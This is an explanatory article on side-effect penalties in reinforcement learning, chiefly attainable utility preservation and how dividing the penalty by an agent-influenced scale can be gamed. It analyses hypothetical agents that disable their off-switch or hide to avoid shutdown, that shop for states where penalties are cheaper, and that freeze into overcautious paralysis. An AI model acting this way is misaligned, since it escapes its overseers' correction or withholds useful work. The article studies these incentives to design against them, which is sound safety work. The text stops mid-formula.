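# Scaling side-effect penalties by quantities the agent can influence

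## What a side-effect penalty is and why designers divide it by something

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward according to how much the agent's actions change the world or what the agent can do. Such penalties are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a reward for a task, and that reward usually leaves out almost everything else. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Alex Turner, who designed one of the best-known penalties, gave the example of the goal "Cross the room", which includes nothing about breaking things or getting in other agents' way.

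Nobody can list every unwanted effect in advance, so the penalty has to work without a list. It also has to allow some damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast two tasks in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, an agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A hard rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette. A penalty can protect the vase and still permit the omelette, but only if its weight is high enough that breaking the vase isn't worth the few moments saved, and low enough that the omelette is still worth making.

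Armstrong and Levinstein used a side-effect penalty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), writing the agent's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a number the designer picks. Researchers now apply such penalties to agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), such agents did favors for one another, and some favors harmed an absent team. Penalizing the harmful favors cut the harm rate among favors set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted favors less often (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so part of the safety gain came from helping less.

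### States, values and a robot in a workshop

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action a is what the agent does in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives a reward. The primary reward R(s,a) is the reward for the task the designer specified, before any penalty. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

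V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from then on, which is the standard definition in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*. Q*(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Both depend on the reward function, and a designer can compute them for a reward other than the primary one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls V*(s) the attainable utility of a reward function at s. The term also fits Q*(s,a), which is the attainable utility that remains after a particular action.

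The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Suppose a robot in a workshop has to carry a box to a bench, and the shortest route passes so close to a lathe that the robot would knock it. The designer adds an auxiliary reward, a reward function that the robot isn't asked to pursue and that serves only to measure how its abilities change. At each step, this reward equals the total speed of the lathes in the robot's room, each as a fraction of full speed. The room has one lathe, which is running at full speed and will keep doing so if the robot leaves it alone. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utility after a no-op is therefore 10. Knocking the lathe would immediately and permanently limit it to four fifths of full speed, leaving an attainable utility of 8, a change of 2.

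### What the penalty measures

That difference of 2 is the quantity at the heart of attainable utility preservation (AUP), a family of penalties on changes in attainable utility relative to the no-op. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, take a set of auxiliary rewards, compute Q* for each, and add up the absolute differences:

P(s,a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ*(s,a) − Qᵢ*(s,∅) |

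P(s,a) is the raw penalty, the measured side effect before any division. It is |8 − 10| = 2 for the robot's shortcut and always zero for the no-op.

Turner and colleagues argue that changes in the agent's abilities can indicate damage to the workshop because a harmful act tends to interfere with many goals at once. A factory uses its expensive equipment to make many kinds of widget, so breaking the equipment impedes many objectives, very likely including the one the designers should have specified. An agent that stays able to pursue a broad set of goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not in the set. In their experiments on gridworlds (small grid-shaped test environments), they drew the auxiliary rewards at random, thirty by default, and found that as few as five were enough.

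Because the penalty uses the absolute value of each change, it counts gains in ability as side effects, even when they damage nothing. This is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding correction. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. Hiding would leave it far more able to earn every auxiliary reward than doing nothing would, so the penalty applies to hiding only if it counts gains as well as losses.

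### Comparing with doing nothing, one step at a time

The formula for P compares the action with a no-op taken in the same state at the same moment. This no-op is called the stepwise inaction baseline, and it replaced two more obvious baselines.

One possible baseline is the state in which the agent started. Under that baseline, the agent can lower its penalty by preventing changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. Another possible baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. Under that baseline, the agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own good work. In a second environment, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a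 belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, the intact vase counted as a deviation, and agents with an absolute-difference penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Branching from the present state removes both problems because each action is penalized once, when the agent takes it. But it can understate effects that take time. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), while doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 for any discount factor γ. With their γ of 0.996, a comparison with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250. They address this by simulating several further steps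 of inaction after both the action and the no-op, then comparing the values at the end.

Inaction can also be a poor standard of safety. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, such a system would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash that inaction would have caused would have spilled it anyway. This matters for scaling too, because each scale that AUP designs use includes the value of a no-op.

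### Why a bare multiplier is hard to set

The simplest way to use the raw penalty is to multiply it by a strength λ and subtract it from the reward, giving R(s,a) − λP(s,a). The agent ignores side effects if λ is too small, and gives up useful work or does nothing if λ is too large.

A cautious designer might start with a huge λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this procedure was safe. They wrote that a designer could make a million small reductions while the agent does nothing, then with the next one jump straight past useful behavior into danger. They also thought that in some cases no safe setting would exist, because any action might have large consequences once people noticed it. Lindner and colleagues similarly point out that the search can miss the useful range if that range is narrower than the steps by which the designer lowers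 λ.

Much of the difficulty is a matter of units. As Lindner and colleagues observe, λ in general has to convert the units of the penalty into those of the reward, besides expressing how much the designer cares about side effects. AUP's penalty already comes in units of reward, but of auxiliary reward, whose size is arbitrary. Let the workshop's designer record lathe speed as a percentage instead of a fraction. Nothing in the workshop changes, yet the attainable utilities become 1,000 and 800 and the raw penalty of the shortcut becomes 200. A λ of 0.1 used to cost the robot 0.2 for damaging the lathe and now costs it 20. (Which changes of this kind a penalty ought to ignore is a question with its own mathematics, the theory of affine invariance.)

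The best multiplier also varies between environments. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment and kept the best. This was possible because each environment had a hidden score for safe behavior. A designer who doesn't know in advance what the side effects will be has no such score. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP without a per-state scale on a large game called SafeLife, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above 0.5 the trained agent stopped moving. The default λ was 0.67 in the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, where the penalty did have a scale.

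### Dividing by a scale

The usual answer is to divide the raw penalty by some quantity that grows and shrinks along with it. The agent then receives

R(s,a) − λ P(s,a) / D(s)

where D(s) is the scale. Suppose D is the attainable utility after a no-op. The shortcut then has a scaled penalty of 2/10 = 0.2, and recording speed as a percentage leaves it at 200/1,000 = 0.2. The penalty has become a proportion, a fifth of what the robot could otherwise have achieved, and λ is the price of losing all of it. With the units gone, λ comes closer to something a person can have an opinion about. Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the primary reward might miss what was intended.

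Designers who divide the penalty by a scale must still choose λ. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) restate AUP with its state-dependent scale, which they justify by the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. They list the lack of a principled way to choose λ among AUP's main limitations. They leave the scale out of their own system because it adjusts λ while the agent runs.

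AUP designs have used three scales:

- A reference-action scale equals the raw penalty of one chosen mild action, so that the penalty counts side effects in multiples of a small, familiar one.
- A level scale equals the attainable utility that remains after a no-op, summed over the auxiliary rewards, as in the workshop calculation above.
- A gap scale equals V*(s) − Q*(s,∅), the value lost by doing nothing for one step, and goes with a version of AUP that measures changes in the agent's ability to earn its own primary reward.

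### The price moves with the agent

Dividing by D(s) means that each unit of raw penalty reduces the agent's reward by λ/D(s). The agent responds to this ratio, which is the effective strength of the penalty. A constant D would only rescale λ, but each of these scales varies with the state, which depends partly on what the agent does or has done. They are therefore agent-influenced scales.

In the workshop example, with λ = 1 and a level scale, suppose the shortcut earns 0.15 more primary reward than the long way round, which disturbs nothing. Damaging the lathe has a raw penalty of 2. At D = 10 the effective strength is 0.1, so the scaled penalty is 0.2 and the robot does better by going round. A second workshop, twenty steps down the corridor, has two lathes at full speed. It adds nothing to the attainable utility in the first room, because twenty steps of discounting shrink its value to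 less than the robot gets by staying. In the second room the attainable utility is 20, so the effective strength is 0.05. Damaging one lathe there has the same raw penalty, but the scaled penalty is 0.1, which is less than the 0.15 the shortcut earns, so the robot hits the lathe.

If the robot can run its errands in either room, its choice of room determines how heavily its side effects are penalized. Walking down the corridor to the room with the larger D incurs penalties because it changes the robot's abilities, but those end on arrival, while the lower penalty rate applies to everything the robot does afterwards. The robot doesn't need a concept of a penalty to exploit this. Training favors the course of action with the highest total after penalties, and side effects reduce that total less in states where D is large.

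A small D causes the opposite problem, an overly strong penalty. A reference-action scale shrinks when the chosen mild action changes almost nothing, and a gap scale shrinks when doing nothing is nearly as good as the best available action. If D falls to 0.1 in the workshop, the effective strength rises to 10. Brushing the lathe so lightly that the raw penalty is 0.02 then incurs a scaled penalty of 0.2, as much as damaging it did before. With penalties that large, standing still can be the best plan even when the task is harmless. As D approaches zero, the scaled penalty for any change grows without limit. Turner and colleagues require the scale to be positive, which rules out dividing by zero but not by a number very close to it.

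## What a scale should and should not make irrelevant

Recording lathe speed as a percentage multiplied the unscaled penalty by a hundred, even though nothing in the workshop changed. Turner and colleagues introduced a scale to remove arbitrary changes like this. They start from a standard fact about the optimal policy, which is the rule for choosing actions that collects the most discounted reward. This policy stays the same if a designer replaces a reward function X with cX + b, where c is any positive number and b is any number. Such a replacement is called a positive affine transformation. Since X and cX + b have the same optimal policy, the choice between them shouldn't affect the penalty.

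The same idea appears in the theory of rational choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that positive affine transformations are the only changes to a utility function that preserve preferences over gambles. The size of the numbers and the position of zero therefore carry no information about what an agent prefers.

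Temperature works the same way. A drop from 10°C to 8°C is a 20% decrease in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit it is a drop from 50 to 46.4, or about 7%. Neither percentage describes the weather, because both depend on where the scale puts zero. The ratio of two temperature drops is the same on both scales, so a drop of 2°C is four times a drop of 0.5°C even when both are converted to Fahrenheit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out the general rule proposed by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, which is to use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate way of assigning the numbers.

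### The invariance proposition

Suppose a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, forever, with a discounted total of G. After the transformation its total is

Σₜ γ^t (c·rₜ + b) = cG + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = cG + b/(1 − γ)

Every policy gains the same b/(1 − γ), and multiplying by a positive c preserves their order, so the best policy remains the best. The same holds for policies that begin with a particular action, which gives the attainable utility under the new reward:

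Q′*(s,a) = c·Q*(s,a) + b/(1 − γ)

Turner and colleagues substitute this into the raw penalty. Both values in each difference contain b/(1 − γ), so it disappears:

P′(s,a) = Σᵢ | c·Qᵢ*(s,a) − c·Qᵢ*(s,∅) | = c·P(s,a)

The raw penalty therefore does not depend on b but still grows with c. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls the result an "equivariance" property, meaning that the output changes in step with the input. The scale cancels c only if it is also a difference of Q-values. A reference-action scale is such a difference because it is the raw penalty of a mild action. It too becomes c times as large, so the ratio P/D does not change.

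Wilson (2025) uses a similar remedy for regret, a measure from a neighboring field of how far an option falls short of a better one. *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties* divides regret by an aggregate of the regrets of all the alternatives, which makes the result independent of both units and zero point.

The proposition covers only the case where the same c multiplies every reward in the auxiliary set. Suppose an action changes two attainable utilities by 2 and 1, and the mild action changes each by 0.5. The scaled penalty is 3/1 = 3. If the designer expresses only the first reward as a percentage, the penalty becomes 201/50.5, or about 4, because the first reward now dominates both sums. Dividing each reward's change by its own scale before averaging avoids this.

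### The added constant

A level scale is a sum of attainable utilities, with nothing subtracted. With n auxiliary rewards, the transformation turns it into cD + nb/(1 − γ). If b is zero, c cancels and the scaled penalty is unchanged. Otherwise, the term nb/(1 − γ) stays in the denominator.

Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward can greatly shrink the scaled penalty. *Conservative Agency* uses a discount factor γ of 0.996, so 1/(1 − γ) is 250. If a single auxiliary reward pays 0.04 per step while the agent leaves things alone and 0.032 per step after some damaging action, the attainable utilities are 10 and 8, and the scaled penalty is 2/10 = 0.2. Adding 1 to the auxiliary reward on every step changes neither the best policy for collecting that reward nor the damage, but the attainable utilities become 260 and 258, and the scaled penalty falls to 2/260, or about 0.008. The designer would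 have to multiply λ by 26 to restore the original penalty.

In the workshop, where γ is 0.9, the same addition raises the attainable utilities from 10 to 20 and from 8 to 18. This reduces the scaled penalty from 0.2 to 0.1. The shortcut is worth 0.15 more than the long way round, so with λ = 1 the robot now takes it and damages the lathe.

Turner and colleagues allow the level scale only when every auxiliary reward is positive, since otherwise the denominator could be zero or negative. A designer whose auxiliary reward is −1 for each broken machine therefore has to add a constant before using this scale. Any large enough constant will do, and the designer's choice sets the strength of the penalty. Even rewards that need no correction involve such a choice. The *Conservative Agency* experiments drew theirs from the range 0 to 1. In a task without an end, drawing them from 1 to 2 instead would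 have raised every attainable utility by 250. None could have exceeded 250 before, so every scaled penalty would have fallen by at least half.

A reader raised this objection with Turner in an online discussion of the gridworld results. The reader argued that adding a constant to all the utilities shouldn't change the agent's reward, and suggested either a scale that ignores such constants or auxiliary goals normalized in advance. Turner agreed, and replied that the guarantee holds only if the denominator is itself the penalty of some action, and that for the time being the choice was up to the designer. Turner also wrote that, in retrospect, the scale could probably be dropped from the equations, because AUP had worked without it on SafeLife. Dropping it would fix the problem with b, since the raw penalty ignores constants, but λ would then have to compensate for c.

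The mismatch between the argument and the formula remains after the exchange. Overman and Bayati justify the scale by appealing to invariance under positive affine transformations, but they offer the level scale, which meets only half of that requirement.

### Beyond constants, and tasks that end

Adding a constant is the simplest case of potential shaping, in which a designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Skalse and colleagues show that this lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state. Differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state therefore don't change, so neither the one-step raw penalty nor a reference-action scale is affected. A level scale shifts by a different amount in each state, so shaping can make the scaled penalty for side effects smaller in one room and larger in another without changing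 the best policy for any auxiliary reward.

The version of AUP that simulates several steps of inaction before comparing values loses some of this protection. The two simulations can end in different states, and the difference between their potentials then enters the raw penalty. A constant still cancels, because it shifts all states equally.

All this assumes that rewards continue forever. In an episodic task, one that ends, such as running a maze, adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent should do. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes this as a question for readers. If leaving the maze earns 1 and everything else earns nothing, the agent should leave. If every step earns 1 more and γ is 0.9, leaving at once earns 2 and wandering forever earns 10, so the agent should wander. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, a constant b corresponds to a potential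 of −b/(1 − γ) in every state, but a potential has to be zero in a state where the task is over.

This matters for AUP because its gridworld episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, after which it can't collect any auxiliary reward. In the earlier example, the auxiliary reward was worth 10 after a no-op. If reaching the goal ends the episode, doing so has a raw penalty of 10, which becomes 260 once the designer adds 1 to the reward at each step. Dividing by a mild action's penalty of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty that rises from 20 to 520. A level scale gives 1 both times, because the penalty and the scale are the same number. So on the step that ends an episode, adding the constant changes the scaled penalty under the mild-action scale but not under the level scale, which is the reverse of what happens on other steps. The change isn't a defect, because the constant has changed the auxiliary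 task by making every further step more valuable. But a designer can't cite the proposition for that step.

Learned values can also behave differently from exact ones. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained several widely used algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games without a final time step. All of them did poorly when the rewards shared a large offset, although in theory the offset doesn't change which policy is best. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward made the algorithms insensitive to the offset. An auxiliary value learned in the same way may therefore not shift by exactly b/(1 − γ), so the shift may not cancel completely in the penalty.

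### The primary reward still has units

λ also has to match the units of the primary reward. Suppose the workshop's designer switches the primary reward from dollars to cents. The shortcut's advantage grows from 0.15 to 15 while the scaled penalty stays at 0.2, so the robot damages the lathe.

The second half of the proposition gives the remedy, which is to multiply λ by the same c:

cR + b − cλP/D = c(R − λP/D) + b

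The right-hand side is a positive affine transformation of the original penalized reward, so the optimal policy is unchanged in a continuing task. A scale computed only from auxiliary rewards cannot do this automatically. A value of λ from one project means little in another unless both use the same primary reward.

### Three separate demands

The affine argument supports less than its use in AUP suggests. Because the size of the auxiliary values is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues normalize "with respect to the agent's situation". But a change of units multiplies an auxiliary reward by the same c in every state, so a single number for the whole task could cancel it. Stanford's *CS234 Problem Session 2 Solutions* gives such a number. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, multiplying them all by (1 − γ)/R_max puts every value between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy. If R_max is replaced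 with the full range, R_max − R_min, adding a constant to the rewards doesn't affect the multiplier either. A scale that varies from state to state needs some other justification, and designers who use one usually have one of two further aims.

- **Independence from units:** rewriting the auxiliary rewards as cX + b leaves the scaled penalty unchanged.
- **Comparability across environments:** the same λ produces roughly the same caution in a small workshop as in a large factory.
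- **Independence from conduct:** nothing the agent does changes the price of a unit of raw penalty later on.

There is some evidence that a level scale makes λ comparable across environments. Turner and colleagues found that in all their gridworlds with a goal to reach, the agent never ended the episode by reaching the goal once λ exceeded 1, although the layouts differed and the auxiliary rewards were random. Ending the episode reduces all attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. The scaled penalty for this extreme event is therefore the same in each gridworld, but that doesn't show that λ = 0.67 permits the same lesser side effects everywhere. The threshold also depends on the goal's reward, so it would have been 10 if reaching the goal had earned 10.

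The invariance proof does not establish independence from the agent's conduct, because it compares two descriptions of one state, whereas an agent's actions lead to another state. In the workshop with two rooms, for example, let the mild action be a dip in the room's power that halves the speed of every lathe there for one step. Its raw penalty is 0.5 in the room with one lathe and 1 in the room with two. The table gives the penalty for damaging one lathe, before multiplication by λ. The range multiplier uses a range of 0 to 2, which covers both rooms.

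| Penalty | One lathe | Same room, speed as a percentage | Same room, 1 added per step | Room with two lathes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw penalty | 2 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided by a fixed 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Level scale | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reference-action scale | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Multiplied by (1 − γ)/range | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reference-action scale makes the penalty independent of units, but the robot can still halve the penalty by walking down the corridor. If the divisor were a fixed 10, the penalty would depend on units, but the robot couldn't change the divisor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires that the agent be unable to change the computation of reward arbitrarily. The reference-action scale formally meets this requirement because the robot never edits the formula, but the robot still chooses the state in which the formula applies.

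Comparability and independence from conduct can conflict. If two robots are confined to separate rooms, one with a single lathe and the other with two, a designer may well want damage to one lathe to count for less in the second room, because the robot there loses a smaller share of its abilities. But if one robot can move between the rooms, the same difference in scale lets it reduce its penalty by doing the damage in the room with two lathes. Whether the variation is a useful adjustment or a loophole depends on whether the agent can get from one state to the other, which the affine argument does not address.

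## Dividing by a reference action or by remaining ability

The first version of AUP scaled its penalty by that of a reference action. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The raw penalty of sending that signal is the ImpactUnit, which the agent re-estimates at every step. Turner thought that people could hardly work out a sensible scale, so the agent measures one using the device instead.

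The agent then maximizes

u − Σ P / (N × ImpactUnit)

where u scores the agent's goal between 0 and 1, and N is a whole number that the designer picks. N does the job of 1/λ. Doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least 0, so the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1. Past penalties keep counting until the end of a long period, such as a century, so N works as a budget. Over that period the agent may plan side effects worth at most N paperclips.

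The size of the unit determines which actions fit within the budget. In one of Turner's examples, an agent stands beside a bucket of paint, and painting the floor is worth 1 under its goal. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals, and painting makes one of them (an unpainted floor) impossible, so the raw penalty is 0.25. With N = 1 and a unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5, and the agent paints. With a unit of 0.2, the scaled penalty would be 1.25, and the agent would not paint.

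In another example, a human is 95% likely to switch the agent off, and disabling the off-switch has a raw penalty of 0.95. Dividing by a unit of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9, which is more than any goal can be worth. An agent that could double its unit to 1 would lower the penalty to 0.95, and with a full point to gain, it would then do better by disabling the switch.

### Guards on the unit

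To prevent this, Turner would give a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects will raise the unit. No goal is worth more than 1, so this penalty rules the action out.

Another safeguard covers the case where a paperclip happens to have unusually large effects. The designer could measure the impact of 50 similar small actions and use the smallest non-zero result as the unit. The agent would repeat this at every step and divide the penalty by the smallest non-zero unit calculated so far. Turner wanted the unit to be at most the impact of a paperclip, so that any error would make the agent too cautious.

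If the current unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets the 1.01 penalty. The agent stops, and if it also signals that it has entered this mode, its operators can take it offline. Turner describes two ways this could happen:

- An all-powerful agent could undo anything, so making a paperclip would change none of its abilities.
- An agent that is certain of being shut down before the period ends, whatever it does, would find that no action has any long-term effect on its abilities. Without the guard, its long-term penalties would all be zero.

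A broken paperclip device would also give a unit of zero. One reader asked whether the agent would have an incentive to preserve the device, and Turner agreed that it would.

Turner wrote that small denominators in utility functions are "generally bad" but thought this one was acceptable, because the unit should rise and fall with the impacts it scales. That is plausible when the agent's resources change, provided it measures the unit and the impacts at the same moment. An agent with a solar system's worth of computers would lose a smaller share of its abilities by making a paperclip, and also by doing most other things.

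The unit falls as this agent grows richer and rises as it uses up its resources, so without the guards, waste would reduce the penalty for later side effects. With other reference actions, the unit can rise as the agent gains resources. When the reference action was a dip in the workshop's power, the unit was larger in the room with more lathes, so having more to lose lowered the robot's penalty. A designer choosing a reference action needs to know whether the unit will rise or fall as the agent gains resources.

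### What the smallest estimate costs

Turner kept the smallest unit so that it would track current circumstances, but a running minimum changes only when the unit falls. After one low estimate, the denominator stays at its lowest past value while the raw penalties still reflect the present.

Measurement noise alone can inflate the scaled penalties. Suppose the true unit never changes, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20%. On average, the smallest of 100 estimates will be about half the true unit, and the smallest of 1,000 will be about 0.35 of it. By then every scaled penalty will have nearly tripled, and no later estimate can bring it back down. In the paint example, the scaled penalty for painting would rise from 0.5 to about 1 after 100 estimates and to 1.4 after 1,000. The agent would stop painting, although nothing about the paint, the floor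 or the paperclip had changed. If the agent also took the minimum over 50 equally small actions at each step, the smallest of the 50,000 estimates made in 1,000 steps would be about 0.15 of the true unit.

The running minimum also weakens one of Turner's formal results. Turner proved that an agent with a fixed unit is dynamically consistent, meaning that it expects to judge a plan later as it judges it now. Turner argues, but does not prove, that this also holds for the running minimum, because the agent never expects its model to change in any particular direction and scales future steps by the updated unit. But even if every estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the smallest one so far can fall but never rise. An agent can foresee this, which would give it a reason to cause its side effects early, while the penalty for them is smaller.

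Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that such an agent might do nothing useful. Turner had published a list of properties that an impact measure should have, and Shah pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all of them. In Shah's example, the paperclip action is familiar and accepted, but any other action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Suppose another action raises the chance of shutdown by one percentage point. If shutdown takes every auxiliary goal from 1 to 0, the raw penalty is 0.01. If a paperclip has a raw penalty of 0.0001, the action's penalty equals that of 100 paperclips, so the agent cannot take it when N is below 100.

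The design makes this more likely, because the agent measures the unit only by its immediate effects but penalizes other actions for their immediate or long-term effects, whichever are larger. Small changes in the chance of shutdown therefore count in the numerator but not the denominator. Turner had noticed this and hoped it would make agents avoid actions people might disapprove of. In reply to Shah, Turner said it might help or might be too restrictive.

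Shah also expected the rule against raising the unit to eliminate about half of all actions, since a small effect on the unit is as likely to be positive as negative. Turner called this a great point. Shah thought that taking the minimum over 50 actions made paralysis even more likely. Turner, who had concentrated on making sure that nothing bad was allowed, agreed that designers would probably want to avoid that. The two safeguards also overlap, because once the agent divides by the smallest unit so far, raising the unit can't lower its current penalties, although it could still keep them from going up later. A designer who keeps the running minimum could therefore consider dropping the rule against raising the unit.

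With the running minimum, an agent can't lower its penalty by splitting an action into smaller steps, as it can with the level scale. The absolute changes along a route add up to at least the change between its two ends, so splitting can't reduce the total raw penalty. The paperclip remains a single action, and the smallest unit never rises, so splitting can't reduce the scaled penalty either. Turner left open whether a penalty should depend on how finely the designer divides time into actions.

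### Dividing by what remains attainable

Turner and colleagues kept the mild action as an option in 2019, but in their experiments they used the level scale:

D(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ*(s,∅)

The agent already needs these values to compute the raw penalty, so the scale requires no paperclip device or extra measurements. The scale is also usually far from zero. At the discount factor used, 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted value of 125. As the previous section showed, the scale changes when the designer adds a constant to the auxiliary rewards, but it has remained the standard example. Overman and Bayati presented it in 2026 as "one natural choice".

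The level scale caps the penalty for destruction. With positive rewards, attainable utility can't be negative, so the agent can't lose more than D, and losing everything gives a penalty of λ. A reference-action scale has no such cap. In the workshop, losing everything has a raw penalty of 10, so with the power dip as the unit (0.5), the scaled penalty is 20λ. Neither scale caps the penalty for gains in ability.

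### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the level scale in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
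- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The experimenters subtracted 2 from a hidden score if the agent caused the side effect. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. Each AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67.

"Model-free AUP" learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. It compared each action with a single no-op. The version labeled "AUP" used the same learned auxiliary values but also had a perfect model of the gridworld. It planned nine steps ahead and, when measuring a side effect, simulated inaction up to the ninth step. Three variants each changed one part of this planning agent. The comparison also included an ordinary agent with no penalty and an agent using relative reachability, an earlier penalty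 from Krakovna and colleagues that counts lost access to states. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for relative reachability, to match its earlier results. A tick marks the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model-free AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, compared with starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
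| AUP, compared with never having acted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, counting only losses | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

Most of the failures could be expected from the first section. Agents that count only losses disable the off-switch, agents that compare the present with what would have happened if they had never acted put the vase back on the belt, and the agent that compares the present with the starting state stops the pallet. Model-free AUP disables the off-switch because comparing against a single no-op understates the delayed effect.

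The table is good evidence for the stepwise comparison and for counting gains as well as losses. It is much weaker evidence for the level scale, because all five AUP agents shared it and Turner and colleagues didn't compare it with a constant or with a mild action. The agent also had little chance to exploit the scale in their gridworlds, since disabling the off-switch was its only way to multiply its abilities and 20 steps would have left little time to benefit.

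### Finishing costs as much as destroying everything

As the previous section explained, the penalty for ending the episode equals the whole scale, so the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ and the agent never finishes once λ exceeds 1. Any other way of losing every ability incurs the same penalty. At λ = 0.67, the agent gets a net reward of 0.33 for reaching the goal, and it would get the same for wrecking everything in the gridworld if that earned a reward of 1. Raising λ above 1 deters the agent from wrecking everything but also from finishing its task, and no value of λ deters only the first unless the designer stops treating the end of an episode as a loss of ability.

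Model-free AUP showed the same effect in Correction. It left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, presumably because the goal beyond the switch was no longer worth reaching.

If λ is too small, the agent isn't cautious enough. In Options, agents with a low λ began to push the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could lower λ step by step until the agent becomes effective, which would reduce the risk of deploying such an agent.

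The discount factor γ also affects which actions the agent can take without a large penalty. Turner and colleagues found that low values of γ created a substantial penalty for moving, and that γ ≈ 0.996 worked best in Options. The level scale explains the size of the effect. Suppose the agent can undo a move on the next step, and its auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state. After the move it could return and continue as before, one step late, so its attainable utility is at least γ times what it was. By the same argument, the original value is at least γ times the new one. The two values therefore differ by a factor of at most 1/γ, and the penalty for the move is at most λ(1 − γ)/γ.

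That is about 0.004λ at γ = 0.996 and 0.11λ at γ = 0.9. With λ = 0.67, the total penalty for twenty such moves would be at most 0.05 in the first case but could be 1.5 in the second, more than the goal is worth. A high γ keeps the penalty for reversible moves small compared with the penalty for lasting damage. But as γ got closer to 1, the auxiliary values became harder to learn, and performance in Options declined.

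### Paying once to lower every later penalty

An agent with a level scale can reduce the penalty for its side effects by increasing what it could achieve. AUP counts this growth as a side effect and penalizes it too. Whether the agent gains depends on how large the penalty for growth is and how long the reduction lasts.

Suppose the attainable utility after a no-op is D₀, and one action multiplies it by k. The raw penalty is kD₀ − D₀, so the scaled penalty is

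λ(kD₀ − D₀)/D₀ = λ(k − 1)

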